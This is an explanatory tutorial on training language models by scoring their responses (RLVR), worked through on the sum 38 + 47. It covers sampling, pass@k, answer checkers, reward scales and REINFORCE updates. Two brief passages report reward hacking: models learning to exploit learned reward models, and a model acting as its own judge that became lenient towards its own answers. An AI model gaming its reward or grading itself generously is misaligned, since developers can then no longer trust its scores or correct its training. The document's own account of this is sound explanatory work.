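# Training a language model towards correct answers by scoring its responses

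## How a language model answers, and what a training trial is

A language model is a program that takes text and continues it. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The resulting model writes fluently but is often wrong. Reinforcement learning is one way to train it further. The model produces responses to a question, a checker (a program or a second model) gives each response a numerical score, and the training software changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Research papers usually call the score the reward and the checker the verifier.

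Arithmetic suits the method because a computer can check an answer instantly. A small sum such as 38 + 47 is enough to show how each step works.

### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A model handles text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or a few digits. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

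The pick is usually random, in proportion to the probabilities. This is called sampling, and it is why a model can give different answers to the same question even though nothing inside it has changed.

The probabilities come from raw numbers called logits, one for each possible choice. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns a set of logits into probabilities:

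probability of a choice = e^(its logit) ÷ (sum of e^(logit) over all the choices)

The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Raising a single logit makes that choice more likely and every other choice less likely, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The logits depend on the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts.

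### The example sum

To add 38 and 47, we first add the ones, 8 + 7 = 15. We write 5 and carry 1 to the tens column, where 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 85. Suppose a model gives one of four answers to this sum. The probabilities are invented, but each wrong answer comes from a recognisable mistake.

| Answer | How it comes about | Logit | e^logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | correct | 0.69 | 2 | 0.20 |
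| 75 | carry dropped | 1.61 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 84 | off by one | 0.69 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 715 | column sums 7 and 15 side by side | 0.00 | 1 | 0.10 |

The e^logit column adds up to 10, so each softmax probability is the entry in that column divided by 10. The model is right one time in five, and its most common answer is wrong. If the software always picked the most likely choice instead of sampling, the answer would be 75 every time and 85 would never come up for the checker to score.

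Developers can make sampling more or less random with a setting called temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of 75 to 0.74 and lowers that of 85 to 0.12. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 0.37 and 0.23. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities in the table unchanged. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this setting to train the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), one of the best-documented cases of the method.

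Treating each answer as a single choice with its own logit is a simplification. Welleck (2025), in the university lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, describes treating either each token or the whole response as one action. Both approaches give a response the same probability, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every digit is a token, then 85 and 84 both begin with an 8, which has probability 0.40, and a 5 follows that 8 half the time, so 85 has probability 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. The single-choice view leaves out the fact that the two answers share a first token. A change that only makes the opening 8 more likely raises the probability of the wrong answer 84 by the same factor as that of 85. In a real model, responses share much more than a first token, since the same parameters produce every token of every response to every question.

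Real responses are also much longer than two digits, because models write out their working first. DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response, and later 65,536. Many different responses end in 85, so the 0.20 in the table is best read as their combined probability.

### One trial

A trial is one attempt at one question. The training software gives the model the text "What is 38 + 47?" and samples a response. With four possible answers, sampling amounts to drawing a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.20 gives 85, one from 0.20 to 0.70 gives 75, one from 0.70 to 0.90 gives 84, and anything higher gives 715. If the draw is 0.13, the response is 85, the checker finds that it matches the stored answer, and the score is 1. A draw of 0.44 would give 75 and a score of 0.

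After the score of 1, the software changes the parameters to raise the logit of 85, so the model starts the next trial slightly more likely to answer 85. After a score of 0, the simplest update rule leaves the parameters unchanged, while other rules lower the probability of 75.

The word "trial" comes from *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992), where it means one cycle in which a network receives an input, produces an output and gets back a single number, which is sent to every unit in the network. A language model trained this way also gets a single score for its whole response. If the ninth of ten lines of working contains a mistake and the final answer scores 0, the score doesn't show which line was wrong.

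Williams's rules change the network after every trial, but developers today pool many trials into each adjustment. The first training run that *DeepSeek-R1* describes produced a model called R1-Zero. For each adjustment, the software sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or 512 trials. The run made 10,400 adjustments, using about 5.3 million trials in total. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

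Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same cycle of sampling several answers to several questions, moving the model towards the correct ones, and repeating on the same data. Lambert writes that such training can involve hundreds or thousands of passes over a few questions, whereas training on written examples usually takes one or two. DeepSeek's run made only 1.6 passes, but it had a large set of questions and sampled 16 answers to each one on every pass. The number of passes is therefore a poor guide to how much practice a model gets.

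### Learning from written solutions and learning from scores

Before scoring a model's responses, developers usually train it on written solutions, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Someone writes "38 + 47 = 85", and the software raises the probability of each token in that text, given the tokens before it. This procedure doesn't use the model's own attempts, so it never detects that the model would have answered 75 half the time.

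In a trial, the model gets no solution to copy, only a score for the answer it produced. If it answers 75 and scores 0, that is evidence against 75, but the right answer could still be 85, 84 or 715. One written solution therefore gives the model far more information than one score.

Welleck gives several reasons to use scores anyway. Supervised training teaches a model to produce probable text, which can be wrong. Good written solutions are scarce, and the available data includes flawed examples such as buggy code. A model trained only on other people's text also gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* also argues that copying human solutions limits a model to the level of those solutions, and DeepSeek skipped the supervised stage for R1-Zero based on that hypothesis. The accuracy gain suggests that the stage is unnecessary, at least for a strong starting model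 and questions with checkable answers. But R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek put a supervised stage back in at the start, with thousands of written examples.

The judge can also be a model, or a program that does something other than compare numbers. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) groups the training that follows the first stage by where the signal comes from. In supervised fine-tuning, it comes from written examples. In preference tuning, it comes from a model trained on preferences, and in the third kind, it comes from a program such as a unit test (a small automatic test of whether code does what it should).

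Unlike written solutions, scores can only reinforce responses that the model already produces at least occasionally. If the probability of 85 were 0.001 instead of 0.20, a batch of 16 responses would contain a correct one less than 2% of the time, and every response in the other batches would score zero.

### One attempt and many: pass@1 and pass@k

The chance that a single attempt is correct is called pass@1. It is ordinary accuracy, and for the example sum it is 0.20. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Each attempt at the sum fails with probability 0.8, so eight independent attempts all fail with probability 0.8^8, and

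pass@8 = 1 − 0.8^8 ≈ 0.83

The model is wrong four times in five, yet the right answer turns up somewhere among eight attempts five times in six.

Benchmarks report an average over many questions, which can mislead by hiding large differences between them. Take two questions, one with accuracy 0.40 and one with accuracy 0. Average pass@1 is 0.20, the same as for the sum, but average pass@8 is only about 0.49, because the model never answers the second question correctly, however many attempts it makes. Accuracy varies this widely in real benchmarks too. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, shows three problems on which a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is almost 1 on the second problem and about 0.39 on the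 third.

Nobody knows a real model's exact probability of success, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from samples. Chen and colleagues gave an estimator that later papers treat as standard. Sample n responses to a question, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all selections of k responses that contain no correct one. With 16 responses to the sum, 3 of them correct, the estimate of pass@8 is 1 − 1,287 ÷ 12,870 = 0.90. If fewer than k responses are wrong, every selection contains a correct one and the estimate is 1. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c ÷ n.

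Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed accuracy c ÷ n into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate of pass@k. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.20, so the true pass@2 is 0.36, and we sample two responses. The probability that neither is correct is 0.64, that exactly one is correct is 0.32, and that both are correct is 0.04. The substitution gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, for an expected value of 0.28. The unbiased estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, for an expected value of 0.36.

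The estimate still needs many samples. Chen and colleagues drew 200 responses per problem for values of k up to 100. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses 256 responses and reports values of k up to 256. At k = 256, the estimate for a single question can only be 0 or 1, so it means little until averaged over many questions.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) interprets the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign that a model can produce some solutions but does not produce them consistently. If so, the gap is also a reason to train the model by scoring its responses, since this could make it usually succeed where it now succeeds only occasionally.

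A high pass@k is of limited use to someone who cannot tell which of the k answers is right. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of its test problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used unit tests to choose among them, but 44.5% when they chose the response with the highest average log-probability per token. Choosing the most common answer also requires no checker, and it raised R1-Zero's score on AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%. On the example sum, this method would lower accuracy, because with enough attempts the most common answer is almost certain to be 75, which is wrong.

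### Origins and present use

The method goes back to Williams, whose 1992 paper named a family of update rules REINFORCE and proved that their average adjustment is in a direction that raises the expected score. Researchers later applied reinforcement learning to language models using human preferences. People chose between responses, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as scores. Welleck cites papers from 2019, 2020 and 2022 for this step. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the second model with an automatic check of correctness and named the result reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Lambert, who worked on it, recalls that the name was first going to be "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name fitted badly because a unit test can verify a program even when many different programs are correct. The gains in *Tulu 3* were modest, with the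 smaller of two models improving from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. OpenAI's o1 had come out two months before *Tulu 3*, and DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. Lambert counts o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first successful deployments of this type of training and writes that the whole industry made it a priority soon after.

Laboratories have since widened the range of tasks and put more computing power into this training, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that interviewed 18 people at frontier laboratories and younger companies in the field. Public figures on how widely they use it are scarce, and the clearest comes from a supplier, Scale AI, which sells training data and services to Google DeepMind and Meta, among others. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 27 February 2026) quotes one of the company's heads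 of product as saying that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from "probably less than a quarter" six months before.

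## Checking an answer and giving it a score

For the question 38 + 47, the training data includes the right answer, 85. The checker determines whether a response, which may be several paragraphs long, gives that answer.

### From response to score

NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a documentation page for developers who write checkers, divides checking an answer into four steps. The checker extracts the final answer from the response, converts it and the reference answer into comparable forms, compares them by some rule, and turns the result into a number.

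A good response to the sum includes 8, 7 and 15 in its working before it gives 85, so developers tell the model to mark its final answer so that code can extract it. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a tutorial that trains a model on GSM8K, every question ends with an instruction to write the answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box. The tutorial's code takes the contents of the last box, removes commas and surrounding spaces, and gives a score of 1 if the remaining characters match the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Because the code compares characters rather than values, 85.0 and "eighty-five" both score 0. A response with no box also scores 0, even if its working is flawless.

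ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, which adapts the code for testing the Qwen2.5-Math models, is more lenient. If there is no box, it looks for the phrase "the answer is", and failing that it takes the last number in the response. It then turns number words into digits, strips units and a trailing ".0", and compares values with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand. For answers that aren't plain numbers, it tries algebra. Run by hand on the example sum, the two programs give these scores:

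| How the response ends | Thinking Machines Lab | ModelScope |
|---|---|---|
| 85 in a box | 1 | 1 |
| 85.0 in a box | 0 | 1 |
| eighty-five in a box | 0 | 1 |
| "The answer is 85", no box | 0 | 1 |
| "carry 1, and 3 + 4 + 1 = 8", then nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 75 in a box | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 in a box | 0 | 1 |

In the fifth row, the working is correct but the response never states the answer, so the lenient program takes the last number it can find, which is 8. The final row shows the opposite mistake, where the program accepts a wrong answer. To allow for percentages, ModelScope's code also accepts a hundredth of the reference or a hundred times it. This is reasonable when the answer is 85%, but when the answer is 85, the code wrongly accepts 0.85 and 8500.

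A checker can reject a correct answer over a detail as small as a full stop. A common GSM8K checker, which Oumi distributes in a slightly modified form, looks for the answer after four hash signs. It accepts "#### 85" but rejects "#### 85." because it keeps the full stop as part of the number. NVIDIA advises developers to choose the narrowest rule that still accepts every valid answer: exact matching for multiple-choice letters, a tolerance for decimals, and symbolic comparison for algebra, which treats x(x + 1) and x² + x as the same expression.

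Checkers built from such rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on maths problems. It used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, after comparing 1,000 of them with human judgments. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, was above 99%. Recall, the share of right answers that were accepted, averaged 86% and fell to 78% on the hardest set. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined answers that one checker had marked wrong and found that 38.5% of them were right. The checker most often rejected these right answers because of differences in wording, followed by formatting and notation.

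The 38.5% and 86% figures are consistent, even though the first sounds much worse. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and the checker's recall is 86%. The checker accepts about 69 answers and rejects the other 31, and 11 of those 31 (36%) are correct.

Better rules recover some of these answers. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that scores rose by 4.66 percentage points on average when the company replaced the maths checker for its public ranking of models with its own program, Math-Verify. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because they put their answers in boxes, which the old checker couldn't read. A later section covers how such errors affect a model in training.

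### Common scales

The simplest scale, used so far, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) uses +1 and −1 instead. With the starting probabilities of the example sum, the average score is 0.20 on the first scale and 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 on the second, although the model's accuracy is the same.

Many developers add points for format. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's score was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally, and that the required format was working enclosed in a pair of tags. In *Implement Reward Function for Dataset*, from the documentation for the widely used training library verl, a wrong GSM8K answer in the right format earns 0.1. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) also awards 0.1 for format, but as a bonus available to both right and wrong answers. *Open-Reasoner-Zero*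 (2025) awards nothing for format.

| Scale | Right, good format | Right, bad format | Wrong, good format | Wrong, bad format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| verl, for GSM8K | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Under verl's scoring, a wrong answer of 75 that is marked as the final answer scores higher than a correct answer of 85 that isn't, because the checker can't find the unmarked answer.

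Separate points for format may be unnecessary. The starting model in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* already produced the required tags most of the time when the prompt asked for them, and it soon did so reliably. An answer outside the tags scores 0, so the correctness score also rewards the correct format. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, reports a similar finding from other work. verl's *Quickstart* gives no format points for GSM8K either.

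### Adding up a real reward function

Some scores have many more components. Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, trained two small models on GSM8K with a four-part score that has a maximum of 7.5. The first part scores a correct answer 4.0, an answer within 10% of the correct one 1.5, and a missing or unreadable answer −0.5. The other parts add up to 1.5 for using all the required tags, up to 1.0 for the tags around the solution (which therefore count twice), and up to 1.0 for the number of calculation steps shown.

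Applied to the example sum, with "full presentation" meaning every tag and more than four steps, the parts add up as follows:

| Response | Correctness | Format | Solution tags | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85, full presentation | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| 84, full presentation | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 85, no tags or steps | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| 75, full presentation | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

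Correctness is worth 4.0 of the 7.5 points, the largest share, and Chawla and colleagues describe it as the dominant part. A well-presented 84 still scores higher than a bare 85, the correct answer. The answer 84 is only 1.2% off, so it earns points for near misses (partial credit has its own section below), while 75 is 11.8% off and earns none. Correctness dominates fully only once every response has the same presentation. Until then, a model can gain almost as much by learning to use the tags as by learning to add. The points for steps also suit this sum badly, because adding two columns takes only two steps, which earn 0.4 points.

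PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.gsm8k* gives much more weight to correctness. An exact answer earns 60 + 20 points, an answer that contains the right digits earns 10, and format earns 5 + 5, for a total of 100. If the correct answer is 85, then 85 scores 100, 75 scores 10, and 185 scores 20 because it contains "85". The 10 format points have no effect because every response gets them. The program puts the working and the answer into one-item lists, then awards the points if each list has one item. For Countdown, a game in which the model must build a calculation that reaches a target number, PyTorch uses a scale of 1, 0.1 and 0, which it describes as the standard convention.

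### Scoring without a reference answer

Many useful tasks have no single right answer to store and compare responses against. Code is the easiest of these to score, because a computer can run it. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, scores programs by running them against test cases. To score a letter, a plan or a mathematical proof, developers need something that can judge the text.

One option is a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. It usually gives each response a score, and the softmax of the two scores is the predicted probability that a person prefers each one. If the scores are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first response is 73%. Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction, so a single score has no meaning by itself. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded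 choices.

Reward models need a lot of data, but more data doesn't guarantee a better one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) compared several on 500 pairs of robot videos. The task was to pick the robot that had made more progress, and guessing would be right half the time. A reward model trained on about a million comparisons chose correctly in 78.8% of pairs, while another trained on about 45,000 robot episodes reached 81.4%. A general model with no special training scored 70.8% when asked for a verdict, and the paper's own method of using the same model reached 87.4%. These results are for video, and accuracy on written answers could be quite different. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

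A language model can judge answers with only a prompt, though a reference answer helps. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses Math-Verify for maths, but for trivia and medical questions it gives a small Llama model the question, the reference and the response's answer, and asks for a yes or no. The judge doesn't see the working, so the working can't bias it. Without a reference, the judge has to work out for itself whether the answer is right. The prompt in *$V_1$* (2026) asks for a rating from 1 (certainly incorrect) to 10 (certainly correct), based on the final answer alone.

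Judges sometimes reject correct answers and accept incorrect ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a judge with a rule-based checker on 500 maths responses. The checker rejected 52 correct responses and accepted no incorrect ones, while the judge rejected 81 correct responses and accepted 168 incorrect ones. One response the judge accepted had miscopied the question and left the answer box empty.

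Huang and colleagues got better results on a harder test, in which judges received only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. A general model with 7 billion parameters had 84% precision and 51% recall, while the best model trained specifically for checking reached 90% and 86%. Error rates evidently depend heavily on the judging model and the answers it is given. Huang and colleagues therefore let the rules decide first and passed only rejected answers to a judge, which raised recall by about 3 percentage points and kept precision above 98%.

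When a request has several parts, a single verdict doesn't show how many of them a response met. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each request into a checklist of yes-or-no criteria. A judge marks each item, and the score is the share of items met. In one of the paper's examples, a response must contain three bullet points, name Paris and avoid the word "travel". A response that meets two of these conditions scores 2/3.

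Averaging several judgments also reduces random error. The variance of one yes-or-no verdict can be as high as 1/4. Dash and colleagues show that the variance of the average over K checklist items is at most 1/(4K), provided the judge's errors on different items are independent. With five items, the limit falls from 0.25 to 0.05. The real reduction is smaller, because a judge that misreads a response is likely to get several items wrong together. Averaging also does not correct for a judge that is consistently too generous or a checklist that leaves out what matters. Even so, training on checklist scores raised results by up to 11.1 percentage points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

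*Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea for tasks that involve looking things up in calendars, databases and email. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each criterion as pass or fail, and a response that met three of five essential criteria scored 0.6. The share of test tasks on which the trained model met at least three quarters of the criteria rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. This is only indirect evidence that the judge was accurate, since the test also uses lists of criteria.

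Using the model in training as the judge avoids the need for a second model. Dash and colleagues tried this with the same checklists and fractional scores. Without safeguards, the model became more lenient towards its own responses, and its accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. To correct this, they kept training the model on labelled examples of judging and penalised it for approving too much. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) also has a model check its own proofs, but it adds a separately trained checker and a further check on whether the faults that checker reports are real. The resulting system reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which shows that the combination works but does not measure how often the checker is right.

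### One number for the whole response

If a score has several parts, the software adds them up before it updates the model. Thinking Machines Lab's code derives one number from each response's score and assigns it to every token in that response. The question's tokens get zero because the aim is to change only how the model answers.

Giving a response a single score based only on its final answer is convenient, because scoring each line would require a person or a model able to judge unfinished work. But a single score discards a lot of information. On the 1 and 0 scale, 75, 84 and 715 all score 0, although each comes from a different mistake. A response with perfect working but no final answer also scores 0.

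The opposite case, where a response with wrong steps gets a score of 1, is harder to notice. Suppose a response to 38 + 47 reads "40 + 47 = 88, and 88 − 3 = 85". The first result should be 87 and the model should have subtracted 2, but the two mistakes cancel, so the final answer is correct and the score is 1. Training then makes both mistakes more likely along with the right answer.

When a model is right one time in five, a score of 1 or 0 carries an average of 0.72 bits of information, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. This is the same whether the response is three tokens long or thirty thousand. Fractional scores carry more information, but different results can still get the same score. For example, there are ten ways to meet three criteria out of five, and all of them score 0.6. The model's update uses only the total score, but NVIDIA recommends storing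 the extracted answer and the separate parts of the score with each response so that developers can see why it got that score.

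## How one score changes the model's probabilities

After the checker scores a response, the training software uses the score to change the model's parameters. Most methods for language models do this with a policy gradient, a rule that moves the parameters in the direction that raises the average score. Researchers call the model's probabilities of giving each response its "policy".

### The average score

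For one question, the average score is the sum over all possible responses of each response's probability times its score. Papers write it as J. With scores of 1 and 0, the example sum has

J = 0.20 × 1 + 0.50 × 0 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.20

which is the model's accuracy. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the whole family of methods from this formula. The checker fixes the scores, so J can rise only if probability moves from low-scoring responses to high-scoring ones.

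The gradient of J has one entry for each parameter, which gives the rate at which J changes as that parameter increases. Changing every parameter in proportion to its entry raises J if the changes are small enough. The learning rate sets how large the changes are.

### Turning the gradient into an average over samples

Since the scores are constants, the gradient of J is the sum, over all responses, of each response's score times the gradient of its probability. This is easy to calculate with four possible answers. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^50 possible ten-token responses, too many for any computer to sum over.

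Sampling would get round this if the sum were an average, with each term weighted by the probability of its response. As it stands, the weights are missing. A rule from calculus supplies them. The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so

gradient of p = p × gradient of log p

To check this with numbers, suppose a small change to the parameters raises the probability of 85 from 0.200 to 0.202. The natural logarithm of the probability then rises by 0.00995. Multiplying this by the original probability of 0.200 gives 0.00199, which is almost exactly the actual increase of 0.002. The match gets closer as the change gets smaller.

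Putting the identity into the sum gives

gradient of J = sum of p × score × gradient of log p = average over sampled responses of (score × gradient of log p)

The software no longer needs to go through every response. It samples some, and because likely responses are sampled more often, it doesn't need to weight them by probability separately. For each sample, the software multiplies two quantities, which Lambert describes as how good the response was and which direction in the parameters makes it more likely.

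The derivation never takes the gradient of the score, so the checker can be any program that returns a number. It can compare characters, for example, even though the output of such a checker jumps from 0 to 1 and so has no useful gradient. The probability that a particular question comes up also drops out of the calculation, because it doesn't depend on the model's parameters.

### REINFORCE

Williams's REINFORCE rule applies this result to each trial:

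change in a parameter = learning rate × (score − baseline) × gradient of log p for that parameter

REINFORCE stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", which describes the formula term by term. The baseline is a reference score, which is zero in this section and explained in the next.

Williams proved that when every parameter has the same learning rate, the average change in the parameters is exactly the learning rate times the gradient of J. The change after a single trial can be very different from the average. The proof also doesn't establish where training will end up. Like other gradient methods, REINFORCE can stop at a point where every small change lowers the average score, even though a much better set of parameters exists further away. Williams had no general theory of when the method converges, and reported that it was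 usually very slow even when it succeeded.

### The update for one sampled answer

In the example sum, the four logits act as the parameters. The logarithm of a softmax probability is

log p = its logit − log(sum of e^(logit) over all the choices)

Raising the logit of the sampled answer by a small amount raises the first term by the same amount. It also raises the second term, by the amount times the answer's probability. Raising any other logit affects only the second term. The rule for a single sample is therefore

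change in an answer's logit = learning rate × score × (1 if the model gave that answer, or 0 if it didn't, minus the answer's probability)

Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives this formula and shows that the changes to the logits always add up to zero. Suppose the model answers 85 and scores 1, with a learning rate of 1:

| Answer | Old probability | Change in logit | New e^logit | New probability |
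|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.20 | 1 − 0.20 = +0.80 | 4.45 | 0.444 |
| 75 | 0.50 | 0 − 0.50 = −0.50 | 3.03 | 0.302 |
| 84 | 0.20 | 0 − 0.20 = −0.20 | 1.64 | 0.163 |
| 715 | 0.10 | 0 − 0.10 = −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

Adding 0.80 to a logit multiplies e^logit by e^0.80, or about 2.23, so the value for 85 rises from 2 to 4.45. After a single correct answer, 85 is now the model's most likely response. The jump is this large because the learning rate is high. At a learning rate of 0.1, the same sample would raise the probability of 85 from 0.20 to only 0.219.

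The change also depends on how likely the answer already was. If 85 had a probability of 0.90, sampling it would raise its logit by only 0.10. Li describes this as self-regulation, since the updates shrink as the model becomes more confident.

### The average update

One trial in five produces 85 and the changes in the table above. The other four score 0 and change nothing. The average change per trial is therefore a fifth of the change in the table, or +0.16 for 85, −0.10 for 75, −0.04 for 84 and −0.02 for 715.

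A general formula gives the same numbers for any set of scores. In the single-sample rule, an answer's logit gains the answer's own score whenever the model gives that answer, which happens with probability p. On every trial, it also loses p times whatever the score was, and the score averages J. Together,

average change in an answer's logit = learning rate × p × (the answer's score − J)

Answers that score above the average go up, and answers that score below it go down. Applying the average changes to the sum once gives these probabilities:

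| Answer | Score − J | Average change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.80 | 0.20 × 0.80 = +0.16 | 0.240 |
| 75 | −0.20 | 0.50 × −0.20 = −0.10 | 0.463 |
| 84 | −0.20 | 0.20 × −0.20 = −0.04 | 0.197 |
| 715 | −0.20 | 0.10 × −0.20 = −0.02 | 0.100 |

Accuracy rises from 0.200 to 0.240. For very small steps, the gain is the learning rate times the sum of the squared changes, which here would be 0.038. The actual gain is slightly larger because the step isn't small.

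The probability of 715 rises slightly, from 0.1000 to 0.1003, even though its logit falls. A probability depends on how a logit compares with the others, and the logit of 75 falls five times as far. A wrong answer can therefore gain a little probability during training when the logit of a more common wrong answer falls further.

In practice, the software estimates the average update from a batch of samples. If 3 out of 16 responses to the sum are correct, the estimated change for 85 is 3/16 × 0.80 = 0.15, close to the true average of 0.16. Other batches will be further off. The change for 85 in a single trial is either 0.80 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.32, twice the average. Averaging over 16 trials reduces the standard deviation to 0.08. Lambert lists small samples and scores of only 0 or 1 among the reasons simple policy gradients are noisy.

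The average formula also limits what Li's self-regulation can achieve. When only one answer is correct and the scores are 1 and 0, the average change in its logit is p × (1 − p):

| Probability of the correct answer | Change when the model gives it | Average change per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A rare correct answer produces a large update, as Li says. But an answer with a probability of 0.001 appears only about once in a thousand trials, so average progress is slow. Average progress is fastest when the model is right about half the time.

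### Why a wrong answer with a score of 0 changes nothing

If the model answers 75 and scores 0, the software still calculates a change to the parameters that would make 75 more likely. It then multiplies that change by 0, so the parameters stay the same and the next trial starts with the same probabilities.

Williams shows that, with two possible actions and scores of 0 and 1, a version of REINFORCE matches an older learning rule called linear reward-inaction. This rule changes the action probabilities only when the score is 1.

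Even so, the wrong answers become less likely over time, because their probabilities fall each time the model gives the correct answer, 85. The model learns nothing from the wrong answers themselves, which make up four in five responses to the example sum, though the computer still has to generate and check them.

This depends on the scoring scale. If a wrong answer scored −1, or if the software first subtracted the average score for the question, sampling 75 would lower its logit. If a wrong answer in the right format scored 0.1, as in the verl scoring described earlier, sampling 75 would raise its logit by 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05. The average update would still favour 85, but repeatedly sampling 75 by chance could raise its probability for a while.

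When every score is 1 or 0 and there is no baseline, REINFORCE amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses. The software raises the probability of each correct response just as it would for a written solution, and makes no update for incorrect ones.

### From whole answers to tokens

Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum:

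log p of the response = log p of the first token + log p of the second, given the first + …

If each digit is a token, the log-probability of the response 85 is log 0.40 + log 0.50, which equals log 0.20. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the update splits into one part for each token. The software multiplies every part by the same score.

Suppose the model in the example sum has separate logits for each digit. The first digit is 8 with probability 0.40, as before, and 7 with probability 0.60. If the model answers 85 and scores 1, the first digit's logit for 8 rises by 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 and its logit for 7 falls by 0.60. For the digit after an 8, the logit for 5 rises by 0.50 and the logit for 4 falls by 0.50.

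| Answer | Before | After, with one logit per answer | After, with logits for each digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.20 | 0.444 | 0.504 |
| 75 | 0.50 | 0.302 | 0.259 |
| 84 | 0.20 | 0.163 | 0.185 |
| 715 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.052 |

The wrong answer 84 loses less probability when the digits have their own logits, because the update also raises its opening 8.

The code for this is short. As Lambert shows, it adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each response, multiplies each total by the response's score (or its score relative to a baseline), and averages over the batch. Training software minimizes a quantity called the loss, so the code puts a minus sign in front of the average. Standard software then computes the gradient automatically.

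This loss is a poor guide to progress because it is lowest, at 0, when every response in a batch is wrong and scores 0. Any batch that contains a correct answer has a higher loss. For example, when the model answers 85 and scores 1, the loss is −log 0.20 = 1.61 before the update and 0.81 for the same response after it. The average score is a better measure. Silberstein, in the online chapter *Reinforcement learning*, tracked it while training a small model with Nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source training code. Each step used 256 responses to GSM8K problems, scored 1 or 0. The number of correct responses per step ranged from 4 to 98 and tended to rise during training.

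### Equal credit for sound and unsound steps

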